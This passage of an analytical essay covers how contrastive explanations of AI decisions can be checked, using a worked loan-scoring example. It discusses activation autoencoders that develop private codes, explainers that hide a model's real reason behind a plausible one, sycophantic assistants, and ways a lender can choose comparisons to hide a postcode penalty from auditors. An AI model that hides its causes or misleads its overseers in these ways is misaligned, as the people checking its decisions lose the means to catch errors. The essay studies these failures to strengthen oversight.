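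An overseer with a foil in mind can't direct the description towards it. If the description of Anna's case doesn't mention her postcode, the model may have ignored the postcode, or the verbaliser may have left it out. But the overseer can edit the description. In the carrot example, Claude was writing a rhyme that would end in "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" throughout the description, along with related words, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation. This changed the rhyme about half the time. An auditor could try the same with Anna's postcode and check whether the decision changes.

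### What the reconstruction score rewards

Reconstruction seems to offer a check on each description, since a poor description should give a poor reconstruction. In July 2026, Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, showed how little the score can depend on details. The study examined an autoencoder that other researchers had released for the model Qwen-2.5-7B. For each specific claim c in a description z, it replaced the claim with a false alternative and measured the drop

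Δr = r(z) − r(z with c replaced)

where r is 0 for a reconstruction no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one.

The original descriptions scored 0.84 on average. Dingeto replaced 1,517 specific claims in them, and only about 2% of the replacements lowered the score by more than 0.05. Only 4.2% lowered it by more than 0.02. Paraphrasing a description hardly affected the score, but masking its main words lowered it drastically. The reconstructor therefore seems to rely on the gist of a description and very little on its particular facts.

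Dingeto calls the 2% a lower bound because the method misses many claims that do matter. In a check with a topic known to be in the activation, the method detected the topic only 28% of the time. If it missed specific claims at the same rate, the true share would be about 7.5% (2.1 / 0.28), which is still low. A claim can be true even if the reconstruction doesn't depend on it, so the audit doesn't show that 98% of the claims were false. The audit also covers only one autoencoder for a fairly small model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from descriptions of Claude Opus 4.6's activations harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although the difference was too noisy to check individual claims.

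Dingeto found a different problem in small artificial models, where researchers can know exactly what each activation contains. In all five standard training runs, the verbaliser and reconstructor developed private codes, which are false statements that the reconstructor had learned to use as signals. A separately trained reconstructor couldn't use most of them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in their own autoencoders by paraphrasing the descriptions and translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so they found little sign of codes that depend on exact wording. But a false statement keeps its meaning when paraphrased or translated, so these tests could miss the kind of code Dingeto found.

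The difference between gist and detail matters especially for contrastive questions, because a description of only the gist of Anna's application would fit Ben's equally well. The colleague needs the one detail that differs, the income, but a high reconstruction score is poor evidence that the description gets such details right. The colleague could still use the description to look for possible causes, then test each one by changing it in Anna's application and rerunning the lender's model.

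## When a tailored answer is faithful to the model

When the colleague changes one detail in Anna's application and reruns the model, the result doesn't depend on trusting whoever suggested the detail. The same procedure can define when an answer fits an overseer's contrast and is still faithful to the model, which is the first half of the fifth premise.

An explainer can tailor an answer in two ways. One is to find out what caused the decision and then use the question to choose which causes to report. The other is to use the question to guess what the listener would accept, and report that. For example, an explainer who cites Anna's missed payment is selecting a true cause, but one who blames her new job is inventing a cause that she is likely to accept.

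We can't always tell from the wording whether a tailored answer is faithful to the model. A customer service agent who never looks at the formula might tell Anna she was refused because she missed a payment. The agent says this because most refused applicants have missed one, and happens to be right. The agent would give the next caller the same reason, though that caller may never have missed a payment.

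Not everyone thinks matching the model should be the main test of an explanation. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026) contrasts this test with a social-constructivist view, which judges an explanation by the meaning people take from it and what they can do with it. The paper warns that both views fail at the extreme, because the first produces faithful explanations nobody can use and the second produces friendly stories "weakly tethered to what the model in fact did". Such stories are a particular concern for overseers, because an overseer who relies on one ends up checking the story instead of the system.

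### The intervention test

Suppose a model gives output P for case a and output Q for case b, and someone explains the difference by citing a set of factors C. To test the answer, we give case a the values that those factors have in case b, leave everything else in a as it was, and run the model again. The answer passes if

f(a, with C set as in b) = Q

where f is the model. If the output is still P, the cited factors did not make the difference.

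| Why did the lender refuse Anna rather than approve … | Answer | Anna's new score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the typical applicant? | Her missed payment | 6 | approved, so it passes |
| Ben? | Her income | 5 | approved, so it passes |
| Anna last year? | Her extra loan | 4 | approved, so it passes |
| Ben? | Her missed payment | 2 | refused, so it fails |
| anyone? | Her new job | 2 | refused, so it fails |

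The missed payment lowered Anna's score, but Ben has one too, so it doesn't explain why the model treated them differently. If the foil is only "approve her", there is no second applicant whose values can be used, so the answer has to specify a new value, such as one loan instead of two.

Madsen and colleagues build a stricter version of this test into their definition of a faithful attribution. The attribution must predict the size of a change in the output before anyone makes the change, so that

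|Δ − Δ̂| ≤ ξ

where Δ is the observed change, Δ̂ is the predicted one and ξ is the error we are willing to accept. If the lender says that the missed payment cost Anna four points, it predicts a rise of 4 without it, and the observed rise is 6 − 2 = 4.

Madsen and colleagues also require the model to have been trained on inputs like the changed one. This hardly matters for a formula, but a language model given an application with the income line deleted may react to the strange form rather than the missing income. A real foil helps here because Ben's €50,000 could appear on any ordinary application.

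A language model may also give different decisions when it reads the same application twice, in which case the test has to compare approval rates. If the model approves Anna in 10 of 100 runs, and in 85 of 100 when her income is changed to Ben's, the income made most of the difference.

### Miller's structural-model definition

Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* gives a formal account of which causes can answer a contrastive question. It starts from a structural causal model, a set of variables and a function that determines each variable's value from the others. In the lender's case, Anna's circumstances determine I, D, M and P, the formula determines her score, and the pass mark of 4 determines the decision.

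Miller takes the definition of an ordinary cause from Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl. A set of values X = x is an actual cause of an event if it meets these conditions:

1. The variables in X really had those values, and the event happened.
2. With some other values for X, and some set of other variables held at their actual values, the event would not have happened.
3. No smaller part of X would do.

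All four of Anna's inputs count as causes of her refusal, because changing any one of them could have led to approval. Miller distinguishes two kinds of contrastive question.

A counterfactual question has a foil that never happened, as in "Why did the lender refuse Anna rather than approve her?" An answer is a pair ⟨X = x, X = y⟩. The values x helped cause the refusal, and the values y, all different from x, would help cause an approval in some situation that the model allows. For Anna, one such pair is ⟨two loans, one loan⟩, and there are more pairs for her other three inputs.

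A bi-factual question compares two things that both happened, as in "Why did the lender refuse Anna but approve Ben?" Here y must consist of values that Ben actually has and that helped cause his approval. Anna and Ben differ only in income, so the only pair is ⟨€40,000, €50,000⟩.

The bi-factual definition also covers changes to the model. Suppose the lender raised its pass mark from 2 in June, and Anna sent in identical applications in May and July. Nothing on the forms can explain why the lender approved the first and refused the second. Miller lets the answer cite a function that differs between the two models, here the higher pass mark. An auditor comparing two versions of a system will often need this kind of answer.

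Miller proves that if we give the first case the foil's values for all the contrastive causes together, the foil's outcome follows. This applies the intervention test to the whole list. A single item may fail the test on its own, so anyone who picks one still has to test it. For example, Clara earns €30,000 and has no loans or missed payments. Her income qualifies as half of a contrastive cause, because some other income would have changed Anna's result and some other income would have changed Clara's. But if we change Anna's income to Clara's, Anna's score falls from 2 to −1.

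### When no single factor makes the difference

Felix earns €20,000, has two loans and one missed payment, and lives in a flagged postcode. His score is 6 − 4 − 4 − 2 = −4, so the lender refuses him. A reviewer asks why the lender refused Felix rather than the typical applicant, who earns €40,000 and has no missed payment but is otherwise the same.

| Change to Felix's application | New score | Decision |
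|---|---|---|
| The typical applicant's income | 2 | refused |
| No missed payment | 0 | refused |
| Both | 6 | approved |

If Felix's income were raised, his application would match Anna's, which the lender also refuses. "Because of his income" and "because of his missed payment" therefore both fail the test, and only an answer that names both causes passes. People like to hear a single cause, but software that always gives just one could not answer this reviewer faithfully.

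The result also depends on which case we change. If we give the typical applicant Felix's income, the score falls to 0. If we give them his missed payment instead, it falls to 2. Either change is enough to lose the approval, although Felix would have had to fix both to gain it. An answer should make clear which applicant's case it changes.

Miller defines a cause without mentioning a questioner, but an explanation has to tell the questioner something they were unsure of. In one of Miller's examples, about a planning system, the cause has two parts and the explanation gives only the part the user didn't know. If the reviewer already knows what Felix earns, the same rule would shorten the answer to "he missed a payment". The reviewer could easily take this to mean that a clean record would have been enough. We should test the whole cause before dropping any part, and keep the known part in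 the answer when the rest would be false without it.

### Three conditions for a faithful answer

A tailored answer deserves to be called faithful if it meets three conditions:

- The diagnosis does not depend on who asks.
- The answer follows from the diagnosis.
- The answer passes an intervention test that the questioner could run.

*Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes what can go wrong when the wish to look good affects the diagnosis. It discusses text classifiers in which a selector highlights some words and a predictor makes the decision from those words alone. Researchers usually call the highlights faithful because the predictor sees nothing else.

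In an invented example, such a system reads a review whose writer found a film about the history of Iran interesting but was "disappointed" that it was so short. The system wrongly classifies the review as negative. "Iran" tips the decision, since replacing it with "Hawaii" would make the verdict positive. But the selector has learned from highlights made by people, who would avoid giving a country as a reason. So it decides on "negative" because of "Iran" but passes the word "disappointed" to the predictor, which reaches the same verdict from that word.

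Jacovi and Goldberg also found signs that highlights can carry hidden information in real systems. They trained another model to predict a classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On news articles in four categories, where chance is 25%, it was right 35% to 42% of the time. They say nothing in the design prevents the predictors from using this pattern, but the result doesn't prove that they did.

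Their remedy is to reverse the order. The model first decides from the full text, the selector then looks for words that support that decision, and the system checks that the model reaches the same decision from those words alone. This resembles Hilton's two stages with a check added at the end. The words are evidence for a decision the model has already made and are not presented as everything that influenced it.

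With a large neural network, the foil can affect the diagnosis itself, so a diagnosis that ignores the question may be impossible. A weaker requirement is that two people who ask about the same fact and the same foil should get the same causes, even if one is a friendly reviewer and the other a hostile auditor. Answers about different foils should also all be true together.

Requiring the answer to follow from the diagnosis rules out the lucky guess by customer service. It also rules out most self-explanations by language models, because the model writes its account without a separate diagnosis to draw on. A language model could meet the requirement if software first reran the decision with several changes and the model then described the results. The requirement is weak on its own, since "something in your application" follows from any diagnosis of why Anna was refused.

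The intervention test has the advantage that a sceptical overseer can use it without trusting the explainer. It has limits, though:

- A factor may fail the test because another would have taken its place. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who is bankrupt and anyone who is under 18. For a bankrupt 17-year-old, removing either fact changes nothing, even if the software stopped at the bankruptcy and never looked at the age.
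- Changing the inputs shows what a model responds to, but not how it gets from input to output. Claude's schoolbook account of adding 36 and 59 correctly predicts what happens to the sum when we change a digit, yet Anthropic found a different method inside the model. Someone who asks how the model added the numbers needs a test that changes its activations.
- Many questioners have no access to the system. Anna can't rerun the lender's model, so someone independent of the lender has to be able to do it for her.

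The conditions therefore complement each other. A test can't cover every answer an overseer will receive, so the overseer also needs to know that the explainer reaches its answers in a sound way. But a diagnosis can be consistently wrong, and only a test will reveal that.

### Questions in words the network does not use

A person may ask about something the network doesn't represent. Suppose the colleague asks whether the lender's language model refused Anna because it considered her less reliable than Ben. Perhaps nothing inside the model corresponds to reliability.

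One reply is to translate the question into changes we can make. The colleague could add or remove facts that people would treat as signs of reliability, such as a long tenancy, and see whether the decision changes. The result would be true of the model whatever concepts it uses, but the answer should say that the result is about tenancies rather than reliability.

Another reply is to build the concepts in. Madsen and colleagues do this in Steerling-8B, which passes its computation through a layer of concepts with human-readable labels. The logit for any token y is then a sum,

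ℓ(y) = Σ φ(c, y) + ρ(y)

where φ(c, y) is the contribution of concept c, and ρ(y) is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. We can subtract this sum for "approve" from the same sum for "refuse", which gives each concept's contribution to the contrast.

An explanation can correctly predict how changing a concept affects the output and still mislabel the concept. Madsen and colleagues imagine a concept labelled "sports" that also carries information about gender. Changing it would have exactly the predicted effect, so the attribution is what they call causally faithful, but someone reading the label would not know that gender was involved. A contrastive answer could pass every intervention test and still mislead the overseer in this way.

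People also read more into an explanation than its label says. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that when a system keeps translating "doctor" with masculine forms, users may conclude that it believes all doctors are men, although it has no explicit beliefs. They want explanations to be faithful and to work the way users will assume they do. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) adds that this second requirement applies only to interpretations, since evidence has no meaning until someone interprets it. For example, "With Ben's income, Anna would have scored 5" is close to the evidence, while "The lender thought Anna was too poor" interprets the evidence as an attitude, which the formula doesn't have.

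### Is there a fact to report?

A more radical objection is that no description of a neural network in terms of incomes and missed payments can be true. Madsen and colleagues cite research showing that two models can be equally accurate but yield contradictory explanations of the same case. If both explanations are equally good, perhaps neither describes anything real.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because the explanations are about different models. The lender uses one of them, and whether that model approves Anna with Ben's income is a matter of fact. The contradiction does count against treating either explanation as a fact about borrowers. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues similarly that, in science, a faithful description of a reliable model can show which features go together with an outcome, but explaining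 the outcome requires knowing how it comes about. The missed payment explains Anna's score, but it doesn't show why people with missed payments default or whether Anna would have defaulted.

The objection is stronger when no short list of factors changes the decision reliably. A language model might refuse Anna, approve her when she writes "€40k" instead of "€40,000", and refuse her again when she adds a comma. Each edit changed the decision, but neither gives the overseer a cause worth remembering. The faithful answer is that the decision was unstable, and an overseer would probably rather know that than hear a tidy reason.

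### Simplifying without deceiving

Any answer short enough to be useful leaves things out, and many also distort. Sullivan (2024) argues in *SIDEs* that distortion isn't a fault in itself, because science depends on deliberate distortions, which philosophers call idealisations. For example, the ideal gas law assumes that gas particles don't interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and ignoring them makes that relation easier to see.

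Other distortions do harm. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution saved computing time by assuming that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Its makers later removed the assumption because it overstated farms' share of the pollution. Sullivan borrows from the philosopher Michael Strevens the view that an idealisation may distort only what makes no difference to the result.

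Will Fleisher had already argued, as Sullivan reports, that feature attributions are idealisations of this kind, because they simplify a model, pick out what makes a difference and concentrate on one causal pattern. Sullivan replies that aiming at this is not the same as achieving it, and proposes ways to check. One is an elimination rule:

f(X − Y) = f(X) for every set Y of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant

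Removing anything the explanation left out should not change the decision. Sullivan knew of no experiment that had applied this rule to explanations of AI systems, but we can try it on Anna.

"The lender refused Anna because of her missed payment" leaves out her loans. If removing them means setting them to zero, her score rises to 12 − 0 − 4 − 2 = 6 and the lender approves her, so the explanation fails. If removing them means giving her the same number of loans as the typical applicant, nothing changes, because she already has that number, and the explanation passes. The sentence is therefore an acceptable idealisation when it compares Anna with the typical applicant, but a false one as a general account of the refusal. If the answer states its foil, the listener can tell which is meant.

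The elimination rule also helps with Clara, where Lipton's difference condition didn't settle whether to name one difference or both. Removing either Anna's loans or her missed payment is enough for approval. An answer that names only one of them passes the intervention test, because changing that factor is enough, but fails the elimination rule, because changing the one left out would also be enough. Naming both passes both tests, since the lender would approve Anna with both changes, and the difference left out, Clara's lower income, wouldn't have helped.

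Sullivan also expects an idealisation to fit its purpose. An applicant who wants to know how to get a loan next time needs advice, which may leave out the main reason for the refusal if the applicant can't change it. Sullivan accepts this as long as the applicant knows that it is advice and not an account of how the model produced the refusal. Advice also has to be right about the world. Telling Anna to earn €10,000 more is useless if the only way to do it is a move that requires her to take out two new loans, even though "with €10,000 more, you would have scored 5" is still true of the formula.

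Even a well-made simplification holds only within limits. In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare simplified accounts of AI models to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers but fails at very large and very small scales. In an example they adapt from Miller, someone identifies a creature with six legs and four wings as a bee. They wouldn't change their mind if told it has three wings, since it has probably lost one, but they might think of a fly if told it has two. What is true of small changes may therefore be false of large ones. Mittelstadt and colleagues say that people can rely on a simplified model only if they know where it stops working.

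An explanation can deceive people even if nobody intends it to. Tekkesinoglu (2026), in *When Explanations Deceive*, traces deceptive explanations to technical limits, people's biases and organisations' priorities as well as malice. Masters, Gallagher and colleagues argue that people are vulnerable to output that merely follows best practice for explaining AI, because they trust systems that seem transparent. A short answer with a clear foil follows Hilton's advice, but this isn't evidence that the answer is true.

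### When to reject the question

Some questions have no faithful answer because they assume something false. An explainer trained to be helpful may supply a reason anyway, so it helps to specify when it should object to the question instead.

The supposed contrast may not exist. If the colleague asks why the lender refused Anna but approved Erik, the right reply is that it refused Erik too. The foil may also be impossible. If Anna asks why the lender didn't offer her half the amount, no difference between her and other applicants is relevant, because the formula only allows approval or refusal. Under Miller's definition, such cases have no contrastive cause, and Miller suggests explaining why the foil could not have happened.

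Sometimes the fact and the foil both happen, and no difference between the two cases explains why. If a language model refuses a loan application on Monday and approves an identical one on Tuesday, and nobody has changed the model, the different outcomes may be due to how it randomly picks words. The question then resembles Lewis's about the radon atom, and the honest answer is that it was chance. An overseer might then ask why a lender decides loans this way.

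More often, a question assumes a false cause. A manager who asks why Anna's unstable employment counted against her should be told that it didn't. The manager still wants to know why the lender refused her, so the reply should also cite the missed payment and name the typical applicant as the comparison.

An explainer can also reject a question to avoid it. Suppose an auditor asks whether the lender refused Anna because of her ethnicity. The lender can truthfully reply that the formula has no input for ethnicity, but if most people in the flagged postcodes belong to one ethnic group, this doesn't address the auditor's concern. The lender should correct the assumption and then report that it would have approved Anna without the flag, which the auditor could find by testing.

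## True answers that mislead, and who chooses the contrast

Anna loses two points for living in a flagged postcode. Without the flag she would score 12 − 4 − 4 = 4, and the lender would approve her. But the flag also applies to the typical applicant, to Ben, and to Anna last year, so it doesn't explain the difference in any of the three comparisons. The answers to the reviewer, the colleague and Anna all pass the intervention test, yet an auditor could read all three without learning that the lender deducts points for where people live.

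The fifth premise requires a tailored answer to be faithful to the model and to avoid misleading the overseer, and these answers meet only the first requirement.

### Causes that both cases share

The flag lowers everyone's score by the same amount, but it doesn't change everyone's decision.

| Case | Score with the flag | Score without it | Does the decision change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 4 | yes |
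| Typical applicant | 6 | 8 | no |
| Ben | 5 | 7 | no |
| Anna last year | 4 | 6 | no |

Only Anna loses a loan because of the flag. It changes the outcome for anyone who would otherwise score at least 4 but less than 6.

A contrastive question can reveal the flag if it has the right foil. Suppose Ida's application is identical to Anna's, except that she lives in an unflagged postcode. She scores 4, so the lender approves her, and only the postcode can explain why it refused Anna rather than Ida. But an overseer who doesn't know about the flag has no reason to look for someone like Ida. If the lender flags a whole city and does all its business there, no such customer exists, and no comparison between two of its customers will reveal the flag. Comparing cases is therefore a poor way to find causes that affect everyone.

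An explanation of a house fire can safely leave out oxygen, because everyone knows that fires need it and nobody proposes to remove it from houses. But the colleague may not know about the flag, and a regulator may well want it removed.

Mittelstadt and colleagues warn that explanations of single decisions can give false assurance. Such an explanation covers only the part of the model that matters to one case, so it is not evidence that the whole model is acceptable. An auditor who has three true answers about Anna still knows very little about whether the lender's formula is fair.

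### What listeners infer from the chosen cause

An answer can also mislead through what it implies. In *Inference From Explanation*, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg give the example of Suzy, who must pass both anatomy and physiology to get into medical school. She knows one subject well and the other badly, but her flatmate can't remember which. When Suzy says she got in because she passed anatomy, the flatmate infers that anatomy was the subject she was likely to fail.

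The inference works because people choose causes in predictable ways. They usually cite the abnormal cause when an outcome needed two causes, but tend to cite the normal one when either would have been enough. A listener who knows these habits can work backwards from the cause a speaker mentions.

Kirfel and colleagues tested this with short animations. In one, two billiard balls each got through a barrier, although one barrier let balls through 80% of the time and the other only 20%. In another, two employees walked into an office with a motion detector, although their boss had told one of them to stay away. Participants chose which of the two causes better explained the result. They then heard which cause another person had cited for a similar scene and had to infer something they had not seen.

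In the first experiment, 154 people knew whether the outcome needed both causes. They rated whether the cited cause was the normal or the abnormal one, from 0 (normal) to 100 (abnormal).

| | Both causes needed | Either cause enough |
|---|---|---|
| People who cited the abnormal cause themselves | 89% | 32% |
| Average judgment that the other person's cause was abnormal | 84.6 | 41.4 |

In the second experiment, 143 people knew which cause was abnormal and judged whether the outcome had needed both causes. Their average rating was 74.1 out of 100 when the speaker cited the abnormal cause and 27.3 when the speaker cited the normal one. Bayes' rule predicts almost the same figures. When people in this experiment chose which cause to cite, 87% chose the abnormal one if both were needed and 33% if either was enough. If the two arrangements are equally likely beforehand, hearing the abnormal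 cause cited should raise the probability that both were needed to 0.87 / (0.87 + 0.33) = 72.5%.

The same habits could make two of the three answers about Anna misleading. A colleague who hears that the lender refused her "because of her income" may infer that her income is unusually low, but the typical applicant also earns €40,000. "Because of her extra loan" suggests that she has borrowed an unusual amount, but the typical applicant also has two loans. The results were similar whether "abnormal" meant rare or forbidden, so a listener might also infer that Anna had broken one of the lender's rules.

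Listeners may also draw false conclusions about how the system works. Suppose the lender that refuses anyone who is bankrupt or under 18 gets many teenage applicants but few bankrupt ones. It refuses a bankrupt 17-year-old and tells his adviser that the reason was his bankruptcy. The adviser knows his age but not the lender's rules. Because the lender cited the rarer fact, the adviser may infer that it refused him only because he was both bankrupt and under 18, and that clearing the bankruptcy would be enough to get him the loan. In fact, the lender would still refuse him because of his age.

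These inferences should be weaker outside the laboratory. Participants in the first experiment knew how the causes combined. Someone who doesn't know this, and thinks the two arrangements equally likely, should put the chance that a cited cause is abnormal at only about (0.89 + 0.32) / 2 ≈ 61%. Kirfel and colleagues also excluded about three in ten recruits because they failed comprehension or attention checks. The speaker in their experiments was a person, and people may infer less from software, especially if they don't expect it to choose causes as a person would.

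### Several true differences

An explainer with several true answers can choose the most convenient one. Suppose the foil is Hugo, who earns €50,000, has one loan and no missed payments, and lives in an unflagged postcode. He scores 15 − 2 − 0 − 0 = 13. He differs from Anna in all four inputs, and she would have been approved if she had matched him on any one of them.

| Change to Anna's application | New score | What the answer suggests |
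|---|---|---|
| Hugo's income | 5 | She couldn't afford the loan |
| Hugo's number of loans | 4 | She had borrowed too much |
| Hugo's payment record | 6 | She was unreliable |
| Hugo's postcode | 4 | The lender penalises some neighbourhoods |

An answer naming any one of these passes the intervention test, but only the last is likely to lead to a complaint against the lender. All four answers would fail Sullivan's elimination rule, because each leaves out other inputs that would have changed the decision. But applying that rule requires access to the model, which the person who hears the answer usually doesn't have.

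### Answering a question and agreeing with a belief

Hilton recommended fitting an explanation to the listener's question, which is different from fitting it to the listener's opinions. Researchers call the latter sycophancy in language models, meaning the tendency to tell users what they already believe or would like to hear.

Suppose two reviewers ask why the lender refused Anna rather than the typical applicant. One says the reason may be her insecure job, and the other says it may be her payment record. Both are asking about the same fact and foil, so both should hear about the missed payment. An overseer could therefore test an explainer for sycophancy by asking the same question with different opinions attached and checking whether the explainer cites different causes.

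The listener's beliefs may still affect which true causes are worth mentioning. The colleague who thought postcodes didn't count needed to hear about the postcode. Telling them corrected a mistake that a sycophantic explainer would have left alone.

Training can encourage sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. They also found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views, so a model that learns from people's ratings may learn to agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering and agreeable. Developers have since replaced all these models, so this evidence is better for showing how sycophancy arises than how common it is now.

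A sycophantic explainer can mislead with true answers. It could mention every missed payment to a reviewer who thinks borrowers are careless, and every low income to a reviewer who worries about poverty. After a week, both reviewers would be surer of what they already thought. The students who wrote about mass murderers for a social scientist or a personality psychologist may have done something similar. Checking answers one at a time wouldn't reveal the explainer's sycophancy, but comparing what it told the two reviewers about the same cases and foils would.

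### When the explainer has something to lose

Unlike a sycophantic explainer, a lender has a stake in the decision it explains. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cases where the explainer and the recipient want the same thing from cases where their interests conflict. A company that builds a tool for detecting skin cancer wants doctors to understand the tool's mistakes. A bank that refuses a loan knows that the customer may use the explanation to challenge the refusal, so it has a reason to make the decision look hard to contest. Someone who expects to keep giving explanations to the same people has a reason to be honest, because a false one would lose their trust. That reason can be weaker for a bank, because a loan applicant may ask only once.

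Bordt and colleagues argue that the bank can get what it wants without lying, because a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings and the comparison cases, and has some control over the model's details. They ran four explanation methods on one model's prediction about one person, which was based on 12 inputs. One version of SHAP gave a large share of the credit to the first input, while another method gave the most to the ninth.

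In the loan example, the choice of comparison cases alone can hide the flag. SHAP gives the flag a value of −2 × (1 − r), where r is the share of baseline applicants who have it, so the value is zero if they all do.

| Baseline applicants with the flag | Attribution to Anna's postcode |
|---|---|
| All | 0 |
| Half | −1 |
| None | −2 |

All three attributions are correct. A lender that wants to avoid discussing postcodes can compare Anna with approved customers from her own neighbourhood and defend this as comparing like with like.

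Later work showed that this kind of choice can be hard to detect. In *Fooling SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling*, Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues (2023) slightly biased the selection of comparison cases without changing the model. This made a sensitive feature look less important, and their simulated audit checks did not catch the bias.

Stating a contrast answers part of Bordt and colleagues' argument. Explanation methods often disagree because they make different comparisons, but "Why did the lender refuse Anna rather than Ida?" has only one answer whichever method we use. However, an explainer with a stake in the decision can still influence the answer by comparing Anna with Ben instead of Ida.

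Bordt and colleagues conclude that after-the-fact explanations are unsuitable between opponents, and that anyone unwilling to trust the deployer should insist on models that people can understand directly. Such models would help an auditor who can see them, but would do less for everyone else, because the lender's formula is about as simple as a model can be and three true answers still hid the flag.

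### What European law lets people ask

The Court of Justice of the European Union's full judgment on the Austrian mobile phone customer, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), describes an explanation that seemed to contradict the decision. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that suggested very good credit. But the assessment behind the refusal rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The Court ruled that, if the two results differed, the company must explain how it reached the one that led to the refusal.

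The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to this explanation for significant, fully automated decisions, mainly so that they can contest them. The company must make clear which personal data it used, so Anna's lender would presumably have to tell her that her address counted, although none of the three contrastive answers includes this.

The Court thought an explanation could work by varying the customer's data, but it didn't specify who chooses the variation. A lender might list Anna's address among the data it used but show only what would have happened without the missed payment. Anna would know that her postcode mattered, but not that it was enough for the lender to refuse her the loan.

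Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, even when a person makes the final decision. The organisation using the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

It is not entirely clear when people can use Article 86. The amended *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), that date applies to the provisions that the July 2026 amendment did not postpone, which include Article 86. But the amendment's official text does postpone the rules that classify credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027, the same date as the oversight duties. Before then, someone refused a loan may have trouble showing that Article 86 covers the decision.

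Under the amendment, the Act will apply to most high-risk systems on the market or in use by that date only if their design later changes significantly. Anna's lender could perhaps avoid Article 86 by keeping its formula as it is, but she would still have her GDPR right.

Public authorities can ask for more. The amendment lets the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, order companies under its supervision to provide access to their systems as well as explanations. The Office can also fine them for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information", so a company could be at fault even if every sentence it supplied was true. But the Office mainly supervises systems that companies build on their own general-purpose AI models and systems on very large online platforms, so Anna's lender would probably answer to a national authority.

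### Who should choose the contrast

The easiest remedy is to state the foil. "Ben earns €10,000 more than Anna, and with his income we would have approved her" gives the colleague no reason to think Anna's income is unusually low, but it still omits the flag.

The lender could also report important causes that the two cases share, but it would need a rule for deciding which ones are important. Anna and Ben both have two loans, a missed payment and a flagged postcode. One loan fewer, no missed payment or an unflagged postcode would each have been enough to change the decision on Anna. If the lender reported every shared cause that could have changed the decision, it would have to list all three, which together with income make up the whole formula. For a model with thousands of inputs, the list could be very long.

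A better rule is to report the shared causes that an overseer might object to. The lender could then add one sentence to its answer: "Anna and Ben both live in flagged postcodes, and without the flag we would have approved Anna." Whether a cause is objectionable is a question of law and policy. A regulator should therefore draw up the list of objectionable causes, since the lender would have an interest in keeping it short.

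Another option is to require the same contrasts for every refusal. The lender might have to compare each applicant with a typical applicant, and then with an otherwise identical person from an unflagged postcode. It could no longer pick a convenient foil for each case, and an auditor could get the comparison without revealing a suspicion. The auditor could also combine the results to see how often the flag changed the outcome, which no explanation of a single case could show. For example, 150 of 1,000 refusals might become approvals without the flag.

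But the lender would know the set in advance and could design around it. Suppose it replaced the flag with a penalty for living far from a branch, and most of its branches were in unflagged postcodes. Changing only the postcode on the form would no longer affect the score, but many of the same people would still lose points. A fixed set may also omit the comparison a particular person cares about, so it works better alongside a tailored answer than in place of one.

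The strongest protection is to let the auditor choose the contrasts and change them at will. The auditor could try all 16 combinations of four inputs with two values each, but 30 such inputs would have more than a billion combinations, so the auditor would have to decide what to look for.

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with this much access usually does better to test the decisions directly, which leaves little need for explanations. They are right when the auditor already suspects that postcodes matter, since a few hundred pairs of applications that differ only in postcode would be better evidence than anything the lender could write. But an auditor who has never heard of the flag needs a reason to test it, which a list of the inputs or a fixed set of contrasts could provide.

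The auditor also has to know that the system being tested is the one that makes the decisions. In the Austrian case, an expert appointed by the national court proposed checking this by having Dun & Bradstreet disclose its formula, the customer's values, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice did not require such a list, but an auditor could use one to catch a lender that left the flag out of its published formula, because the formula would give Anna a 4 when her recorded score was 2.

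The list would also contain foils that the lender had not picked. Because it includes other people's data, it would go first to the supervisory authority or a court, as trade secrets do. The authority might find Ida on the list even if Anna never learned about her.

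## Whether contrastive answers help people check AI decisions

An auditor who has Ida's application can compare it with Anna's and find the postcode flag. The sixth premise of the argument for tailoring is that answers to such comparisons help overseers judge a system's decisions better. Only experiments can settle whether they do. Researchers have run many experiments on contrastive explanations, but few tested whether people noticed a system's mistakes.

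### Liking, trusting, predicting and catching errors

An explanation may please people, make them trust the system, help them predict its decisions or help them catch its errors, and it can do any one of these without the others. For example, a reviewer may trust the lender more after a clear answer about Anna without being able to predict its decision on the next application. Even a reviewer who can predict every refusal may not know which refusals are wrong. *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a 2026 paper on how people judge language models' answers, also distinguishes predicting a model's behaviour from judging whether a given answer is correct.

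Catching errors matters most to an overseer. Being able to predict the system's decisions also helps, because an auditor who knows how it treats new cases knows where to look for problems. Trust is a benefit only if the system is reliable, since more trust in a faulty system makes oversight worse. Whether people like an explanation matters mainly because they may ignore explanations they dislike.

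Even a rise in accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 of the lender's decisions without explanations and another 100 with them, and 20 in each batch are wrong.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right decisions accepted | 60 of 80 | 68 of 80 |
| Wrong decisions overturned | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
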